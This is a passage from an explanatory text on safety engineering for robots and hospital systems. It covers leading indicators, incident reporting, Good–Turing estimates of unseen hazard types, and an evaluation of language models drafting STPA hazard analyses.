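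The check on the brakes needs a margin to be useful. If the drop sensor detects a stair exactly 70 centimetres ahead, any increase in stopping distance is already dangerous by the time the check detects it. The designers would need to aim the sensor further ahead, perhaps at 90 centimetres, and act when the stopping distance reached 80.

Leveson also recommends signposts, which are foreseeable changes that should prompt a new analysis. Buying new floor mats could be one. Somebody would then test the mats under the drop sensor before putting a black one in a fire doorway.

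To decide what to monitor, Leveson asks whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the system's life, and does not estimate how likely that is. Such estimates can be badly wrong. Boeing's 787 had two battery incidents in its first 52,000 flight hours, although the assumed rate was one in 10 million. But almost any assumption could fail, so engineers still need priorities. Leveson ranks indicators by the severity of the related hazard.

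There is little evidence that this approach works. At a drinking water plant, researchers used an extension of STPA to find 43 warning signs, of which 37 were new to the plant. Its managers and staff adopted 14. This shows that the method produces signs practitioners consider useful, but not that it prevented any accidents. Leveson acknowledges that the approach needs more careful evaluation, and in 2026 still described it as "proposed". The approach also depends on a hazard analysis that reveals the assumptions.

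Indicators don't help if people ignore or disable them. Before the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, the plant turned off the refrigeration that kept a toxic chemical cool and raised the threshold of the high-temperature alarm to match. NASA was collecting 600 measurements a month on the Shuttle before the loss of Columbia, and none of them helped predict the accident.

### Feeding incidents back into the list

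Once a machine is in use, its incidents can reveal hazards that the analysts missed. The radiotherapy department in Erlangen used staff reports to add 16 failure modes to its original list of 23. According to Kornek and colleagues, a safety officer worked back from a reported incident to failures that could have contributed to it and suggested risk scores. A team from several professions then reviewed the new entry, and it appeared as a button on the reporting screens.

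One of the 16 concerned a guard, a patient validation system that allows the radiation beam to start only for the right patient. The system refreshes at intervals. If it refreshed every 15 seconds, for example, staff might be able to start treating the next patient before it blocked the beam. This flaw ranked second from last among the new entries by risk priority number, so a hospital that addressed only the highest-ranked entries would not have fixed it.

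The reports were less useful for estimating how often failures occur. The department used a statistical test to compare the number of reports with the experts' ratings. After 15 months it had raised one of the 23 ratings and could not disprove the other 22. It never lowered a rating, because a lack of reports might only mean that staff hadn't reported the failure.

Feedback of this kind works best for frequent, mild events. Few of Erlangen's reports described an adverse event, and a hospital can't wait for several fatal events before completing its hazard list. About a third of the reported inconveniences were still relevant to the risk analysis. A porter's complaint that the delivery robot blocked a corridor for two minutes could lead someone to ask what would happen if it did so during a fire.

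### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

An incident log can also indicate how often to expect something new. The method comes from Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, who worked together as codebreakers in the Second World War. If a log contains N events, and n₁ types of event appear in it exactly once, the chance that the next event will be of a new type is about

n₁ / N.

Suppose the delivery robots' log has 200 incidents, 12 of which are the only examples of their type. The chance that the next incident will be of a new type is about 12/200, or 6%. This estimate comes from removing each incident from the log in turn and checking whether its type appears among the other 199. The type would be missing in 12 of the 200 cases.

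Unlike capture-recapture, the Good–Turing rule needs only one log, and it estimates how often people will run into the missing hazards, not how many there are. It doesn't estimate how serious they will be. The result depends on how finely staff divide incidents into types, and with only 12 types recorded only once, chance alone could shift the estimate by several percentage points.

The rule assumes that future incidents will come from the same mix of causes as past ones, and that assumption fails for a robot that can take on new tasks. Suppose the language-model planner takes on new tasks that produce 20% of all incidents, and 70% of those incidents are of new types. If the old tasks still produce new types 6% of the time, the overall chance that the next incident is a new type is 0.8 × 0.06 + 0.2 × 0.7, or about 19%. The old log still gives 6%, because it contains nothing from the new tasks.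 The hospital could keep a separate log for each kind of task, but a new task would start with an empty one. If its first five incidents were all of different types, the rule would give a 100% chance that the next one is also a new type. That estimate is too crude to use, but it shows how little anyone has learned about the task's hazards.

Safety improvements also distort the percentage. If engineers prevented half of the incidents of known types, the chance that the next incident was of a new type would rise from 6% to about 11%, even though new types would be no more frequent. Dividing n₁ by operating time is better. Twelve types seen only once in two years suggest about six incidents of new types in the next year, provided the robots' work stays the same.

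### Language models as hazard analysts

Engineers have started to use language models to draft hazard analyses, which the models can do quickly and cheaply. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025), which covers work on automated driving, concludes that model-drafted analyses may contain inaccuracies and need human oversight.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that applies STPA. An ordinary program creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and kind of unsafe control action. A language model must fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply, so the model can't skip a category. But the model also drafts the hazards and the control structure, so it can still leave a blocked exit out of the hazards or a porter out of the control structure.

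For an emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system, models from five companies listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system on average. One model gave truncated answers in eight slots, which the tool recorded as "not applicable". The tool logged the substitution, but a reader who skipped the log could mistake a missing answer for a judgement that there was no danger.

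Tetteh and colleagues also ran the tool on its own design, treating the language model, the automatic checks and the engineer as controllers. The hazards included an unlogged model call and a tampered system description that misled the analysis. They used the results to write 21 principles for the analysis and eight for the machinery around it, then tested which of these principles appeared in different models' analyses.

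| Models | Principles for the analysis | Principles for the machinery |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 18 of 21 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | 12 of 21 | 3 of 8 |

Stronger models clearly produced fuller analyses, but these scores don't measure the share of real hazards found. A program assigned the scores by searching for keywords, and they agreed only moderately with a language model's scores for the same texts. More than doubling the length of the tool's description, without adding any components, raised the weaker pair's score for the machinery from 3 to 8. No safety engineers analysed the same systems for comparison.

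The principles reduced errors. The researchers wrote 20 requests designed to provoke mistakes, such as invented citations and overconfident conclusions. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average score rose from 1.03 with no special instructions to 1.85 with the 21 principles.

A language model may be most useful as an extra hazard-analysis team. Human teams often miss hazards that other teams find, and all the experiments in the study cost only tens of dollars in model fees. Engineers still have to read the output, and reviewing 183 unsafe control actions at five minutes each would take about 15 hours. If the robot's planner is also a language model, both models may miss the same hazards, as RoboGuard's planner and guard might. A manufacturer could check for this by comparing the model's list with the incidents that happen after launch.
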